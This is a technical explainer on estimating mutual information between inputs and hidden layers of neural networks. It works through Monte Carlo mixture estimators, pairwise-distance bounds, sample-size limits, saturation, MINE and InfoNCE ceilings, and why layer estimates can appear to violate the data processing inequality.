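One way to approximate an integral is to evaluate the function on a regular grid. With 10 points along each axis, a layer of d neurons needs 10ᵈ evaluations. That is 1,000 for 3 neurons, 10 billion for 10 neurons, and an infeasible 10¹²⁸ for 128 neurons. Most of the grid points would also lie where the density is nearly zero.

The integral above is the average of −log g(z) over points z that follow the density g. Monte Carlo integration estimates it by drawing points at random from g and averaging −log g(z) over them, so the points concentrate where the density is high. Each draw takes one of the N centres at random and adds Gaussian noise to it. Because g is a known function, the estimate has no systematic error. Its random error is the standard deviation of a single value of −log g(z) divided by the square root of the number of draws, so halving the error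 takes four times as many draws, whatever the dimension.

The dimension affects the error only through the spread of the individual values. If the centres are far apart compared with the noise, the standard deviation of −log g(z) is √(d/2) nats. For 128 neurons this is 8 nats, and a million draws reduce the error to 0.008 nats.

The calculation can involve numbers too small for a computer to represent. If two hidden vectors differ by 1 in each of 128 neurons and the noise level is 0.1, the bell curve around one vector contains a factor of e^(−6400) at the other, which a computer rounds to zero. *On the Entropy of General Mixture Distributions* (2026) avoids this by working with logarithms throughout and factoring out the largest term before adding. For two terms with logarithms a ≥ b, this means calculating log(eᵃ + eᵇ) as a + log(1 + e^(b−a)).

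Evaluating g at one point requires comparing it with all N centres. With 10,000 inputs and 10 draws around each centre, estimating one entropy takes a billion comparisons. *Numerical evaluation of Gaussian mixture entropy* (2025) lists the amount of computation as a drawback of Monte Carlo integration. Standard software can reduce the number of comparisons by skipping distant centres, and Goldfeld and colleagues note that many packages need only about log N operations per point on average.

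### The sample propagation estimator

In the first noisy layer, only h(Z) needs estimating, because h(Z|X) is exactly the entropy of the layer's own noise:

h(Z|X) = (d/2) log(2πe n²).

In deeper layers, the noise from earlier layers also contributes to h(Z|X). For this general case, Goldfeld and colleagues developed what they call the sample propagation estimator:

1. Pass each of the N inputs through the network with the noise on. Record the layer's output before it adds its own noise.
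2. Centre a Gaussian with standard deviation n on each recorded vector, and average these Gaussians to get the mixture g.
3. Draw random points from the mixture and average −log g(z) over them. This estimates h(Z).
4. Choose one input and pass it through the network many times, with fresh noise in the earlier layers each time. Build a mixture from the recorded vectors and estimate its entropy as in step 3. Repeat this for every input.
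5. Average the entropies from step 4 to estimate h(Z|X), and subtract this average from the estimate of h(Z).

In step 3, Goldfeld and colleagues draw the same number of points around every centre instead of picking centres at random, so each centre gets its correct share of the points.

Step 4 takes a lot of computation. The estimator's accuracy guarantee assumes as many passes per input as there are inputs. For 4,096 inputs, that means about 17 million passes through the network and 4,097 mixture entropies for one layer at one moment in training. Plotting Î(X;Z) over training means repeating the calculation at every point.

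### Four inputs worked by hand

For example, a first layer might have one neuron and four equally likely inputs. Before noise, the neuron's outputs are 0, 0.1, 1 and 1.1. The noise level is 0.1, so the bell curve around each output has a height of 3.99 at its centre.

Suppose the first random draw picks the centre 0.1 and adds noise of 0.05, giving z = 0.15. At this point the curve centred on 0.1 has a height of 3.52, the curve centred on 0 has a height of 1.30, and the other two are practically zero. The mixture density is the average of the four heights, about 1.20, and its negative log is about −0.19. The table shows this draw and two others.

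| Centre | Noise | z | g(z) | −log g(z), in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.05 | 0.15 | 1.20 | −0.19 |
| 1 | −0.12 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| 0 | +0.08 | 0.08 | 1.70 | −0.53 |

These three values average −0.05 nats. With many more draws, the average settles at h(Z) ≈ −0.08 nats. The three-draw average is this close by luck, since its typical error is about 0.4 nats. With 10,000 draws, the typical error falls to 0.007 nats.

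The other entropy is exact: h(Z|X) = ½ log(2πe × 0.01) ≈ −0.88 nats. Both entropies are negative, as differential entropies can be, but their difference is positive:

I(X;Z) ≈ −0.08 − (−0.88) = 0.80 nats.

The maximum for four equally likely inputs is log 4 ≈ 1.39 nats. The chain rule splits the 0.80 nats into information about which cluster the input belongs to (near 0 or near 1) and information about which member of that cluster it is. The gap between the clusters is nine times the noise level, so the output almost always identifies the cluster, which contributes log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats. The two inputs within each cluster are only one noise level apart, so guessing the nearer centre would be right about 69% of the time, and this part contributes about 0.11 nats out of a possible 0.69. Widening the spacing within each cluster to 0.2 would raise it to 0.34 nats.

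A second layer shows why step 4 of the algorithm matters. Suppose its neuron doubles the first layer's noisy output and adds fresh noise of the same strength, 0.1. This also doubles the earlier noise, so the total noise level is √(0.2² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.22. This gives h(Z₂|X) ≈ −0.08 nats and h(Z₂) ≈ 0.71 nats, so I(X;Z₂) is about 0.78 nats. That is slightly less than in the first layer, consistent with the data processing inequality. Counting only the second layer's own noise would give −0.88 nats for h(Z₂|X) and 1.59 nats for I(X;Z₂), which is more information than the four inputs contain.

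In this linear example, the total noise is still Gaussian and has a simple formula. With a nonlinear activation function such as tanh, the total noise usually isn't Gaussian, so step 4 approximates its density with a mixture.

### The estimator for Gaussian dropout

Adilova and colleagues adapted the mixture to Gaussian dropout. If the random factors have standard deviation r, the bell curve for an input x has standard deviation r|fᵢ(x)| along the axis of neuron i, where fᵢ(x) is that neuron's output before dropout. For example, when r is 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.1 for an output of 1 and 0.01 for an output of 0.1.

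For Gaussian factors, the conditional entropy formula from the previous section, summed over the neurons, becomes

h(Z|X) = Σᵢ E[log(r |fᵢ(X)| √(2πe))].

In the example, the output of 1 contributes −0.88 nats and the output of 0.1 contributes −3.19 nats. An output of exactly zero would contribute minus infinity. The softplus function, log(1 + eᵘ), avoids this because it is always positive. Adilova and colleagues used it in their fully connected network.

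Monte Carlo sampling estimates h(Z) by generating several noisy copies of each hidden vector and averaging the negative log density of the mixture over all the copies. To save time, the mixture can be built from only some of the hidden vectors. This shortcut can only raise the expected value of the average, because noisy copies of the omitted vectors may land where the smaller mixture has little density. The resulting Î(X;Z) can even exceed log N.

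Adilova and colleagues tested the estimator on Gaussian inputs passed through the function f(x) = 2x + 0.5, followed by dropout. The estimate of h(Z|X) stabilized as the number of samples grew, in both low and high dimensions. Binning gave values that were too low with wide bins and too high with narrow ones, and in high dimensions it quickly reached its ceiling of log N. The new estimate was slightly above one from a method designed to give a lower bound, as expected. This agreement supports the estimator, but less strongly than a match with a known exact value would.

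The formula for h(Z|X) requires everything before the dropout layer to be deterministic. Adilova and colleagues therefore measured only the first dropout layer in each network, and say that later layers would need a different estimator.

They also studied information dropout, which uses log-normal noise whose strength the network learns for each input. Its training loss already includes an upper bound on I(X;Z). With softplus activations, this bound has a simple formula, so they could track the bound during training without building a mixture.

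### Bounds that need no sampling

Kolchinsky and Tracey avoid random draws by using the distances between pairs of mixture components. For N equally likely inputs and Gaussian noise of equal strength in every neuron, their entropy bounds give a lower and an upper bound on the mutual information in the first noisy layer:

I(X;Z) ≥ −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ (1/N) Σⱼ exp(−|sᵢ − sⱼ|² / 8n²) ],

I(X;Z) ≤ −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ (1/N) Σⱼ exp(−|sᵢ − sⱼ|² / 2n²) ].

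The average inside the logarithm is roughly the fraction of inputs whose hidden vectors are hard to distinguish from sᵢ. If a quarter of the vectors coincide with sᵢ and the rest are far away, the average is 1/4, and input i contributes log 4 to the outer average. The two formulas differ only in how quickly a vector's contribution to the inner average shrinks as its distance from sᵢ grows. The lower bound uses the Bhattacharyya distance, a measure of overlap, and the upper bound uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

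Both bounds are exact when the hidden vectors form clusters that are far apart and the vectors within each cluster coincide. They are loosest when many vectors are a few noise levels apart. The table shows this for two pairs of inputs at a noise level of 0.1. The pairs are so far apart that only the spacing within each pair matters.

| Spacing within each pair | Lower bound | I(X;Z) | Upper bound |
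|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 nats | 0.69 nats | 0.69 nats |
| 0.1 | 0.75 nats | 0.80 nats | 0.91 nats |
| 0.2 | 0.91 nats | 1.03 nats | 1.26 nats |
| 0.6 | 1.38 nats | 1.38 nats | 1.39 nats |

The second row matches the four-input example. With a spacing of 0.2, the bounds are 0.35 nats apart, and extra computing time cannot narrow the gap. More draws can bring a Monte Carlo estimate closer to the mixture's entropy.

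The bounds do change smoothly with the positions of the hidden vectors. Kolchinsky and Tracey recommend them for maximising or minimising entropy or mutual information, where an optimiser needs gradients. Goldfeld and colleagues considered the bounds but chose Monte Carlo integration, which they described as the fastest method they knew of.

A simpler upper bound replaces the whole mixture with a single Gaussian that has the same mean and covariance. *Numerical evaluation of Gaussian mixture entropy* describes this bound as loose. In the four-input example it gives 1.63 nats, which is looser than the obvious limit of 1.39. In their dropout test, Adilova and colleagues found that the bound became very loose as the dimension grew.

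*On the Entropy of General Mixture Distributions* (2026) proposes a closed-form approximation based on the overlaps between components. If the approximation falls outside the possible range, the method moves it to the nearest limit. For mutual information with N equally likely inputs, this range is zero to log N. The paper tests the approximation against a Monte Carlo estimate.

### Integration error and statistical error

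Integration error arises because the Monte Carlo average uses finitely many random points, so it differs slightly from the mixture's exact entropy. Statistical error arises because the mixture comes from finitely many hidden vectors, so its density differs from the true density of Z.

More draws reduce the integration error without any new data. For neurons with outputs between −1 and 1 before noise, and M draws around each of the N centres, Goldfeld and colleagues proved that

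mean squared error ≤ 2d(2 + n²) / (n² N M).

For three tanh neurons with a noise level of 0.1, 4,096 centres and 100 draws around each, the bound guarantees a typical error of at most 0.054 nats. The actual error can be much smaller, about 0.002 nats if the centres are far apart.

Drawing more points from the mixture does not reduce the statistical error. In the previous section, a neuron with a noise level of 0.01 carried about 4.6 bits of information about a number x between 0 and 1. With only ten sampled values of x, the mixture has ten components, and even its exact entropy gives an Î(X;Z) of at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. Drawing a billion points from this mixture would approximate that Î(X;Z) more precisely, but it would still be at least about 1.3 bits too low.

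In the first noisy layer, the mixture is the exact density of Z if the N inputs in the dataset are the only possible ones, as in the four-input example. The only error is then integration error. If the inputs are a sample from a larger population, such as all photographs of cats and dogs, the mixture only approximates the density, so there is also statistical error. Deeper layers have statistical error in both cases, because noise from the earlier layers can produce infinitely many values of S from a single input.

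When the inputs are a sample, the mutual information estimate for the first noisy layer is too low on average, because the mixture's entropy is on average lower than the true density's, while h(Z|X) is exact. In deeper layers, the estimates of both h(Z) and h(Z|X) tend to be too low, so the error in their difference can be positive or negative.

Statistical error can be studied on its own in binary neurons, because their outputs can be counted without computing an integral. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) estimated the entropy of random binary vectors from 1,000 samples. The true entropy rises in proportion to the number of dimensions, but the estimate began to fall below it at about 8 dimensions and levelled off at log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits.

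Researchers often have to use fewer samples than the theoretical guarantee requires. For their noisy network on the task with 4,096 inputs, Goldfeld and colleagues calculated that guaranteeing an error of about 0.8 nats would require 4 billion samples. They used 4 million, after finding that additional samples did not change the results. The guarantee covers the worst possible distribution, so the smaller number may well have been enough. But they acknowledge that resampling the data can reveal how much an estimate varies but cannot detect its bias.

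## Why do estimates fail when a layer has many neurons?

For a fixed number of samples, estimates of I(X;Z) become less reliable as a layer gets wider. The hidden vectors in a wide layer usually lie so far apart that no realistic sample shows how the distribution fills the space between them. The Gaussian mixture estimate then approaches the logarithm of the sample size, whatever the layer has learned. Other estimators also have upper limits, or depend on assumptions about the data that may be false.

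### The error bound

Goldfeld and colleagues proved a bound on the average error of their estimate Î(X;Z). For a layer of d neurons with outputs between −1 and 1 before noise, the average error is at most

2cᵈ/√N + d log(1 + 1/n²) / (4√N).

Here N is both the number of inputs and the number of noisy passes per input, n is the noise level, and c is a constant greater than 1. The bound leaves out integration error.

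The term with cᵈ comes from estimating the two entropies, h(Z) and h(Z|X), each with an error of up to cᵈ/√N. This bound grows exponentially with the number of neurons, d. If c were 2, each extra neuron would double the bound, and we would need four times as many samples to offset that. Ten extra neurons would require about a million times as many.

The other term comes from averaging the uncertainty about Z over a sample of inputs. This uncertainty can differ between inputs by at most ½ d log(1 + 1/n²), so its standard deviation is at most half that. Averaging over N inputs divides the standard deviation by √N. The term grows only in proportion to d. For 10 neurons, a noise level of 0.1 and 10,000 inputs, it is about 0.12 nats.

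The bound does not depend on the number of pixels in the input, so for layers of the same width, estimating the mutual information is no harder with large photographs than with small ones.

For the task with 4,096 inputs, this bound required 4 billion samples, although the estimates stopped changing at 4 million. With 4 million samples, the bound guarantees only that the error is at most about 25 nats, which is three times the largest possible value of I(X;Z) in this task. The support for those estimates is therefore their stability, not the theorem.

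### Why the exponential growth is unavoidable

Goldfeld and colleagues proved that any estimator of h(Z) that is accurate for every distribution needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with d, even when the noise level is known exactly.

The proof for weak noise uses layers of d neurons that each output only −1 or 1 before noise is added, so each hidden vector is one of the 2ᵈ corners of a d-dimensional cube. If the noise is weak enough, the corner nearest to the noisy output Z is almost certainly the original hidden vector. The entropy h(Z) is then almost exactly the entropy of the corners plus the known entropy of the noise, so an accurate estimate of h(Z) would also give the entropy of the corners. But earlier results in statistics show that estimating the entropy of a discrete variable with 2ᵈ possible values to within a small error η takes at least on the order of 2ᵈ/(ηd)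 samples.

For example, a layer of 20 neurons has about a million corners. One network might use all of them equally often, and another might use only a random half equally often. The two entropies differ by 0.69 nats, but 100 samples from either network will almost certainly all be different, so they can't be used to tell which network produced them. Larger samples would contain enough repeats to distinguish these two networks, but other distributions are harder to tell apart.

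For a fixed noise level, the proof replaces the corners with an error-correcting code, a set of points chosen so that a receiver can tell them apart despite the noise. The number of points can grow exponentially with d, though more slowly when the noise is stronger. Stronger noise therefore makes estimation easier, but neither stronger noise nor assuming a smooth distribution removes the exponential growth.

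Estimates may need far fewer samples for a trained layer than for an error-correcting code if the layer's hidden vectors form a few clusters or lie near a low-dimensional surface.

### Saturation

Suppose two inputs give hidden vectors that differ by 0.2 in every neuron, and the noise level is 0.1. With one neuron, picking the vector nearer to the noisy output identifies the wrong input 16% of the time. With d neurons, the distance between the vectors is 0.2√d, but the noise along the line between them is still 0.1. With 25 neurons, the vectors are ten noise levels apart, and this method is wrong about three times in ten million.

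When all N hidden vectors are this far apart, the bell curves of the mixture barely overlap. At a randomly drawn point, the density is 1/N times the height of a single curve, so the mixture's entropy is h(E) + log N. In the first noisy layer, Î(X;Z) is then log N, so doubling the number of inputs adds 0.69 nats. Training can move the hidden vectors without changing the estimate, as long as they stay far apart.

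If the N inputs are the only possible ones, a saturated estimate for the first noisy layer is correct, but it shows only that the inputs remain distinguishable. If the N inputs are a sample from a larger population, the true mutual information may be much higher.

Binning saturates in the same way. In the MNIST network, the binned entropy stayed near ln(10,000) = 9.21 nats with only two bins per neuron. Goldfeld and colleagues also calculated the binned entropy of each neuron in the third layer separately, and found changes that the whole-layer value did not show. For every bin width they tried, the average entropy per neuron fell by at least 0.002 nats per epoch (one pass through the training data), or about a quarter of a nat over 127 epochs.

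The limit is easier to state for binary networks because the number of possible outputs is known. According to *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, an entropy estimate based on counting needs roughly k²/(log k)² samples for a layer with k possible outputs. The roughly 800 validation samples of the 4,096-input task are enough for about 7 binary neurons, and the 10,000 test images of MNIST for about 10. By the same rule, 20 binary neurons would need billions of samples.

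### Why the bias differs between layers

Estimating entropy from a small sample usually gives too low a value. Suppose someone flips a fair coin twice and calculates the entropy from the observed frequencies. Half the time, both flips agree and the estimate is zero. Otherwise it is 0.69 nats, the true value. The average estimate is 0.35 nats, half the true entropy.

The same thing happens with Gaussian mixtures because entropy is concave, meaning that the entropy of an average of distributions is at least the average of their entropies. Each sample of inputs gives a different mixture. The average of these mixtures over all possible samples is the true density of Z, so their average entropy cannot exceed h(Z).

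Goldfeld and colleagues also showed that this shortfall exactly equals the mutual information between the set of sampled centres and one random point drawn from the mixture. In a narrow layer with many samples, the point could have come from many different centres, so it carries little information about which ones were sampled. In a wide layer, the point lies close to one centre and nearly determines that centre's position. For a noise level of about 0.1 and layers of 12 to 10,000 neurons, making the shortfall negligible for every distribution requires at least 2^(0.99d) samples, where d is the number of neurons. That is about 900,000 samples for 20 neurons and about 10³⁸ for 128.

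In the first noisy layer, Î(X;Z) is too low on average by the same amount as the estimate of h(Z). In later layers, the estimate of h(Z|X) is also too low, which raises Î(X;Z), so the net bias can differ between layers in size and sign.

Consider an extreme case in which a later layer is so wide that repeated passes of the same input give hidden vectors many noise levels apart. Both mixtures are then saturated. With N inputs and R passes per input, the estimate of h(Z) is h(E) + log N and the estimate of h(Z|X) is h(E) + log R, so

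Î(X;Z) = log N − log R.

With 10,000 inputs, Î(X;Z) is 4.6 nats if each input gets 100 passes and zero if each gets 10,000. The first layer of the same network would give 9.2 nats if it were saturated. None of these numbers depends on what information about the input the later layer retains.

### Neural and contrastive estimators

Some estimators train a second neural network instead of modelling the density of Z. The best known is MINE, short for Mutual Information Neural Estimation, which Belghazi and colleagues introduced in 2018. The second network, called the critic, compares real pairs with shuffled pairs. A real pair is an input and its own hidden vector, and a shuffled pair is an input and the hidden vector of another input. The critic gives each pair a score T, and for any critic with bounded scores,

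I(X;Z) ≥ (average of T over real pairs) − log (average of exp(T) over shuffled pairs).

Training adjusts the critic T to maximize the right-hand side. The two sides are equal if T is the logarithm of how many times more often x and z occur together than they would by chance.

The estimate can fail because a few very rare shuffled pairs with high scores can dominate the average of exp(T). McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, illustrate this with a critic whose scores range from 0 to F. Suppose all N real pairs in a sample score F and all N shuffled pairs score 0. The estimate is then F, however large F is. But an event with probability 1/N has at least a one in four chance of never occurring in N samples, so shuffled pairs might score F with probability 1/N even though none in the sample did. The true average of exp(T) would then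 be at least exp(F)/N, and the right-hand side would be at most log N.

The original MINE paper claimed that the number of samples needed grows only polynomially. McAllester and Stratos traced this claim to an error in the proof, which applied a standard inequality to the score instead of to its exponential.

Contrastive estimators such as InfoNCE turn the comparison into a multiple-choice test. The critic receives one input and K hidden vectors, one of which belongs to that input, and assigns a probability to each. The estimate is log K plus the average log probability of the correct vector. A log probability is never positive, so the estimate cannot exceed log K. For a batch of 128 pairs, the ceiling is 4.85 nats, even if the critic always gives the correct vector a probability of 1. A ceiling of 20 nats would require a batch of about 485 million pairs.

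### A limit on guaranteed lower bounds

McAllester and Stratos proved that a similar ceiling applies to every estimator that, for any distribution, has at least a 99% chance of not exceeding the true mutual information. With N samples, where N is at least 50, such an estimator returns at most 2 log N + 5 nats with at least 96% probability. For 10,000 samples, the ceiling is 23.4 nats. Guaranteeing a value of 100 nats would take more than 10²⁰ samples.

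The proof uses the fact that mutual information never exceeds entropy, so a lower bound on mutual information is also a lower bound on entropy. Given N samples from a discrete distribution with very high entropy, we can construct a second distribution that keeps the probabilities of the most common outcomes, up to a number proportional to N², and spreads the remaining probability evenly over an equal number of other outcomes. The second distribution has so few outcomes that its entropy is at most 2 log N plus a constant. The less common outcomes of either distribution rarely occur twice in N samples, so samples from the two distributions show similar patterns of repeats. An estimator that reliably stays below the entropy of the second distribution must therefore return equally low values for the first.

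*Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) gives a related limit of log N on lower bounds, and concludes that the number of samples must grow exponentially with the mutual information. This requirement is separate from the factor cᵈ, which grows with the number of neurons. A wide layer that carries only 2 nats does not reach the limit, but its mutual information may still be hard to measure.

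An estimator can return larger values if it gives up the guarantee. McAllester and Stratos suggest fitting one model to the distribution of Z and another to the distribution of Z given X. A model's cross-entropy is the average negative log probability it assigns to the data. It is never below the true entropy, and an ordinary sample is enough to measure it. Subtracting the second model's cross-entropy from the first's gives an estimate of I(X;Z), which can be too high or too low depending on how well each model fits.

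### Kernel-based Rényi measures

Another approach replaces the usual entropy with one calculated from similarities between samples. Wickstrøm, Løkse and colleagues (2019), in *Information Plane Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Matrix-Based Rényi's Entropy*, calculate the similarity between hidden vectors zᵢ and zⱼ as exp(−|zᵢ − zⱼ|²/w²), where w is the kernel width. Dividing the N × N matrix of similarities by N gives a matrix whose eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_N are never negative and add up to 1. The entropy formula can therefore treat them as probabilities:

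S = −Σ λᵢ log₂ λᵢ.

The same calculation gives an entropy for the inputs. Multiplying the two matrices entry by entry and rescaling the result gives a joint entropy. The sum of the two entropies minus the joint entropy is a substitute for mutual information.

The error bound for this entropy does not depend on the number of neurons, and Wickstrøm and colleagues applied the method to VGG16, a large image classifier. However, the quantity it estimates depends on the kernel and is not I(X;Z). Applying an invertible map to the layer can change this quantity by changing the distances between hidden vectors.

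The entropy of a batch of N vectors cannot exceed log₂ N, which is 6.6 bits for the batches of 100 that Wickstrøm and colleagues used. If the kernel is much narrower than the distances between vectors, every eigenvalue is about 1/N and the entropy is close to this limit. If the kernel is much wider, all the similarities are close to 1 and the entropy is close to zero. To avoid both extremes, Wickstrøm and colleagues chose the width for each layer that made its similarities agree best with the class labels, and updated it during training. This choice favours widths that separate the classes, and a change in the measured value can come from the new width as well as from the layer.

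### Compressing the data first

If high-dimensional data depend on only a few underlying numbers, one can find those numbers first and estimate the mutual information from them. *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (Butakov, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2023) does this with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input to a short list of numbers and reconstructs the input from them. If the reconstruction is perfect, the compression is invertible and leaves the mutual information unchanged.

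They tested the method on pairs of synthetic images with known mutual information. Each image showed a blurred spot or a rectangle that depended on two or four numbers. All four conventional estimators they tried failed on the raw images. After compression, a weighted nearest-neighbour estimator was the most accurate. It infers the density from the distances between neighbouring samples.

Imperfect compression can lose all the relevant information. Butakov and colleagues proved that for any amount of mutual information, there are variables for which the linear autoencoder with the smallest average squared reconstruction error reduces it to zero. For example, suppose a layer has two independent neurons. One has a standard deviation of 1 but contains only noise from earlier layers. The other has a standard deviation of 0.1 and carries all the information about the input. If this autoencoder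 compresses the layer to one number, it keeps only the noisy neuron, which preserves 99% of the variance but none of the information about the input. If the compression discards only independent noise, the mutual information does not change.

Butakov and colleagues also applied the method to an MNIST classifier, compressing both the images and each layer's output to four numbers. Earlier work had estimated the images' intrinsic dimension at about 12 or 13, so the compression probably lost some information. By the data processing inequality, the mutual information between the compressed variables is at most the original I(X;Z).

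*Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) also assumes low-dimensional structure, but only in the dependence between the two variables. It finds that neural estimators can be reliable under this condition, and adds consistency checks, a bias correction and confidence intervals. Sliced mutual information avoids high-dimensional estimation by averaging mutual information over low-dimensional projections, but it is a different quantity from I(X;Z).

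### Vector copulas

A vector copula describes how two variables depend on each other, separately from how each is distributed. Chen, Ou and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Mutual Information Estimation with Vector Copulas*, train an invertible network for each variable to transform it to a standard distribution. This leaves the mutual information unchanged and makes it equal to minus the differential entropy of the copula. They fit the copula with a mixture of up to 32 simple Gaussian models and use held-out data to choose how many. Limiting the complexity of the copula means less data is needed.

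The table shows average estimates based on 10,000 pairs of synthetic images. An autoencoder first reduced each image from 256 pixels to 16 numbers.

| Estimator | Blurred spots, true value 1 nat | Blurred spots, true value 7 nats | Rectangles, true value 1 nat | Rectangles, true value 7 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINE | 0.89 | 5.46 | 0.81 | 5.39 |
| InfoNCE | 0.86 | 3.83 | 0.78 | 3.86 |
| Vector copula | 0.92 | 6.53 | 0.83 | 5.02 |

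All three were fairly accurate at 1 nat and too low at 7 nats. The vector copula was the most accurate for the blurred spots, but MINE did better for the rectangles at 7 nats. Chen and colleagues suggest that the dependence between the compressed rectangles was too complicated for a mixture of Gaussian copulas. The vector copula method also needs a good model of each variable on its own, which is hard to learn for high-dimensional data such as images.

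### Estimator benchmarks

*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) compared nearest-neighbour, critic-based and diffusion-based estimators. The diffusion-based method trains networks to remove noise from data, and calculates the mutual information from how much the denoised output for one variable changes when the network is also given the other. Some tests used synthetic distributions, and others used real images paired so that the mutual information was known. In the simplest pairing, each image is matched with a random image of the same class. With ten equally common classes, the mutual information is log 10 ≈ 2.3 nats, because the two images have only their class in common.

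Each type of estimator did best in some of the benchmark's tests. Nearest-neighbour methods need little computation but often fail in high dimensions. Critic-based methods work better on complex data but do poorly when the mutual information is large. Diffusion-based methods have no theoretical limit on how much mutual information they can estimate, but they need more computation, and in some tests less computationally demanding methods did better.

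*MIST* (2025) trains a network on many datasets with known mutual information to estimate the value directly from samples. It needed far fewer samples than KSG, a standard nearest-neighbour estimator, which missed some accuracy targets even with about 500 samples. A good result on simulated data does not guarantee accuracy on hidden layers, whose distributions may be unlike any in the training set.

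### How to check an estimate

Researchers can check an estimator by running it on synthetic data with known mutual information, using the same number of neurons, samples and noise level as the real measurement. For example, if 10 independent Gaussian neurons have a standard deviation of 1 and a noise level of 0.1, the mutual information between their values before and after noise is 23.1 nats. An estimator that uses a mixture built from 10,000 samples cannot return more than 9.2 nats, so it fails this test. Harder tests should include nonlinear dependence. Butakov and colleagues create such tests by starting with correlated Gaussian vectors, whose mutual information has an exact formula, and turning them into images with invertible maps. Goldfeld and colleagues tested their estimator on an error-correcting code with 2³² points in 32 dimensions.

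Repeating the estimate with half and a quarter of the samples can reveal saturation. If each halving lowers Î(X;Z) by about 0.69 nats, the estimate is following log N. A stable value is more encouraging but can still be wrong. In the extreme case above, where both entropies are saturated, Î(X;Z) stays the same if the number of inputs and the number of passes per input are halved together, so it is better to vary them separately.

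Changing the noise level is another check, although it also changes the true mutual information. If a layer's values before noise are spread smoothly over all d dimensions and the noise is already weak, halving the noise in the first noisy layer should add about 0.69 nats per neuron, or 6.9 nats for 10 neurons. A much smaller increase suggests that the estimate is close to its ceiling, but the true value also levels off, at log N, if there are only N possible inputs. For binned or kernel estimates, one can vary the bin or kernel width and see whether the ranking of the layers changes.

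One can compare each estimate with its ceiling, which is log N, or log K for a contrastive estimator. Suppose a mixture estimate for the first layer, built from 10,000 inputs, gives 9.15 nats, which is 0.06 nats below the ceiling. That value would result if about 9% of the inputs formed indistinguishable pairs and the rest were fully distinguishable. A difference of a few hundredths of a nat between two such estimates can therefore come from a small fraction of the inputs, even if the graph's axis makes it look large.

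## Why can the estimate rise from one layer to the next?

In a feedforward network, the data processing inequality means that the true I(X;Zₗ) cannot rise from one layer to the next. Published estimates sometimes rise anyway, and the causes fall into four groups. The researcher may have measured a rounded or noisy copy of each layer, which the inequality does not cover. The estimate may be higher for a wider layer simply because it has more neurons. Sampling error may differ between layers. Finally, the researcher may have measured only part of what the network passes forward, or added something to it, in which case the rise can be real.

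### Copies of layers do not form a chain

Suppose a network has four equally likely inputs, and its first layer maps them to 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The next layer multiplies these values by 100. Each input has a distinct output in both layers, so the mutual information with the input is log 4 ≈ 1.39 nats in both.

Suppose a researcher adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 to a copy of each layer's output. In layer 1, the noise is ten times the spacing between neighbouring outputs. The best guess at the input from the noisy copy is right 28% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, and Î(X;Z₁) is about 0.006 nats. In layer 2, the outputs are 0, 10, 20 and 30, so the same noise almost never makes one output look like another, and Î(X;Z₂) is 1.39 nats. The estimate is more than 200 times higher, although layer 2 only rescales layer 1's outputs.

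Geiger explains that the noisy copies of the two layers, M₁ and M₂, need not form a Markov chain, even though the layers themselves do. The network computes layer 2 from the exact value of Z₁, so M₂ can reveal details about the input that the noise hid in M₁. For example, any of the four inputs could have produced an M₁ of 0.7, but an M₂ of 20.4 almost certainly came from the third.

Applying the chain rule in both orders, as in the proof of the inequality, gives

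I(X;M₂) − I(X;M₁) = I(X;M₂|M₁) − I(X;M₁|M₂).

For the exact layers, the first term on the right would be zero, because Z₂ adds no information once Z₁ is known, so the difference could not be positive. For the copies, that term is about 1.38 nats and the last term is practically zero, which accounts for the whole rise.

The result changes if the noise is part of the network itself. Layer 2 then multiplies the noise from layer 1 by 100 along with the signal, and can't recover the information lost to that noise.

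| Where the noise is | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 1.39 nats | 1.39 nats |
| Added to a copy of each layer | 0.006 nats | 1.39 nats |
| Injected into each layer | 0.006 nats | 0.006 nats |

Binning has the same problem as measurement noise. Suppose there are two equally likely inputs, and a neuron outputs 0.01 for one and 0.05 for the other. With 30 equal bins between −1 and 1, each bin is about 0.067 wide, so both values fall into the same bin and the binned mutual information is zero. A tanh neuron in the next layer with a weight of 100 and a bias of −3 turns these values into −0.96 and 0.96, which are in different bins, so the binned mutual information rises to 1 bit. This example is realistic because classifiers often have to enlarge small differences.

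### Rounding inside the network

Rounding causes no such problem if later layers receive the rounded values. In a binary network, for example, the next layer receives exactly the pattern of zeros and ones that a researcher counts.

In a deterministic network of this kind, the estimates obey the inequality if the researcher uses the same inputs for every layer and calculates the entropy directly from the observed frequencies. If two inputs share a pattern in one layer, they also share a pattern in the next. Groups of inputs can merge but never split, so the entropy of the observed groups can't rise, even when the sample is far too small to estimate the true entropy.

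When two successive layers in such a network have equal estimates, the map between their observed patterns must be one-to-one. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* used this to interpret a small network trained on FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images. The estimate for the last hidden layer fell for part of training and later rose towards the estimate for the layer before it. The paper concluded that the last layer had probably become redundant and might only be rearranging the previous layer's bits, although confirming this would require looking at the patterns.

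That increase happened over training, which doesn't violate the inequality. The inequality relates different layers at one point in training and doesn't restrict how a single layer's value changes as the weights change.

### Wide layers

Suppose a network's layers, counting the input as the first, have 12, 3, 2, 12, 2 and 2 neurons. The network computes the fourth layer's 12 values from the third layer's two, so the true mutual information with the input can't be higher in the fourth layer than in the third. A binned estimate could still be higher in the fourth layer because it has more neurons.

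With 30 bins per neuron, two neurons have 900 possible combinations of bins, and 12 neurons have about 5 × 10¹⁷. More combinations raise the maximum possible estimate, but the estimate rises only if the neurons divide up the inputs differently. For any input, twelve identical neurons would all fall into the same bin, so they would give the same estimate as one neuron.

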